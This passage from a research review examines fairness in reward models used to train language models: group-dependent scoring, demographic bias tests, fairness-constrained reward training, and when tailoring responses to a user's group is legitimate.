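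Their most successful method penalises the difference between the average scores of the two sets of responses under the same prompt. It received the highest ratings for even treatment and lost little of the gain in helpfulness. However, responses written for the group in the prompt still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than responses written for the other group, and no method made the language model as even-handed as it had been before this training.

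### Scores that vary with the user

An earlier study, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, January 2026), found larger reactions to the user but cannot show whether they create an incentive. A language model wrote one response to each of 127 questions without any information about the user. Three reward models then each scored every response seven times, once with no description of the user and once with each of six psychological profiles. These profiles describe states of mind, not protected attributes.

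The direction of the effect differed between reward models. When the prompt described the user as distressed and vulnerable, ArmoRM scored the same response 0.76 standard deviations higher, but a Skywork model scored it 1.12 lower and DeBERTa-RM scored it 1.08 lower. Harry and colleagues conclude that a language model trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users and one trained with the Skywork model would learn to neglect them.

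That conclusion does not follow from scores for a single response. If the Skywork model lowered the score of every response to a distressed user by 1.12 standard deviations, the highest-scoring response would still be the same as for any other user. The lower scores could also mean that the reward model penalizes responses that give distressed users too little reassurance, in which case training would teach the language model to give more. To tell these explanations apart, a study needs to score at least two responses to each question, one reassuring and one not, and measure whether the difference between their scores changes with the profile.

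Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, also points out that this kind of training relies on the relative ranking of responses, not their absolute scores. Elle compared the opinions that seven reward models favoured with those of 60 demographic groups in American surveys. The models consistently agreed more with some groups than others, and most with people from the American South and people with less formal education. This raises a separate fairness concern, but it doesn't show that a reward model favours using *S*, because a preference for one group's opinions can lead a language model to give those opinions to every user.

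Elle's tests of stereotypes are more relevant. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Without more information, the right response is that nobody can tell. A reward model that gives the highest score to "the Muslim" is rewarding a guess based on religion. Elle found such biases in the reward models, though they varied between models.

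### Training a fairer reward model

Developers could also try to correct the reward model before using it. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains reward models under a constraint based on demographic parity, equalized odds or counterfactual fairness. The constraints apply to the probability the reward model assigns to the response people preferred. Under their version of demographic parity, the average probability must be nearly the same in every group. Their version of counterfactual fairness compares groups only among people with the same value of a permitted attribute, such as age, so it differs from the condition on individuals described earlier.

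Training minimises the usual loss plus a penalty for breaking the constraint, and raises the penalty while the constraint is still broken. Choi and colleagues used preference data from people whose demographic details were known, and tested three small language models on questions like Elle's, whose context doesn't reveal the answer. With the demographic parity constraint, the bias score fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma-2-2B, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3-Mini and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B. Accuracy on these questions stayed about the same or improved.

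A reward model can satisfy these constraints and still favour tailored responses. Suppose the people in each group choose the response tailored to their own group 80 per cent of the time, and the reward model reproduces this exactly. It gives the preferred response the same average probability in both groups, so it satisfies the demographic parity constraint, but tailoring responses still increases the language model's reward. The constraint ensures that the reward model reflects each group's preferences with similar confidence, but it is not designed to make *S* worthless.

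Choi and colleagues also give a theorem that a language model trained on the constrained reward will be at least as fair as one trained on the ordinary reward, apart from a small error. But the theorem defines fairness using the same kind of average, so it doesn't rule out tailoring. In the multiple-choice tests, the reward model chose the answers itself, and in a separate test of toxic language, it picked the best of ten responses. These tests show that the reward model's choices improved, but they don't show what a language model would learn by training on its scores.

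### When tailoring is legitimate

Some responses ought to depend on the group, so removing every bonus would be a mistake. Demir and colleagues label 379 of their 2,582 pairs as cases where the group matters. These include requests for notable female or male film-makers, and medical questions where sex or race changes the assessment of risk. For another 466 pairs, such as requests for gift ideas, they accept either a general or a tailored response.

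For a medical question, the essential feature might be which treatment would help the person. A language model that doesn't know this can use the person's sex to estimate it, much as a doctor can use race in diabetes screening. For a question about saving money, a person's income and debts matter, and a user who has given them gains nothing from advice chosen by race. In one of the study's examples, a language model suggested workshops run by Black-led organisations and churches to a Black user, but told a white user to claim an employer's matching pension contributions, advice the Black user could presumably have used too.

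Harry and colleagues want language models to adapt to a user's state of mind, but they also want reward models to give the same response the same score for every user. These aims conflict because, if anxious users need reassurance and confident users don't, a reassuring response has to score higher relative to a plain one for anxious users than for confident ones. If the reward never varied with the user, knowing the user's state would have no value, and training would not reward the language model for adapting.

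Demir and colleagues tried to preserve legitimate tailoring by applying their corrections only to the pairs where the group should make no difference. On prompts where the group does matter, ratings of the responses stayed close to their starting level, whereas they fell under ordinary training. But the method that produced the most even treatment also led to fewer correct answers on questions that required treating groups differently. The gap between groups in yes-or-no decisions about people grew as much as it did under ordinary training.

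The labels involve moral judgements, which Demir and colleagues acknowledge are open to dispute. Language models assigned the labels under a policy that the researchers wrote with domain experts. The policy requires anyone who says a response should depend on the group to name the specific content that would change. A developer could apply the same rule to a reward model by checking that it gives any bonus for that content and not for differences in tone or assumed user ability.
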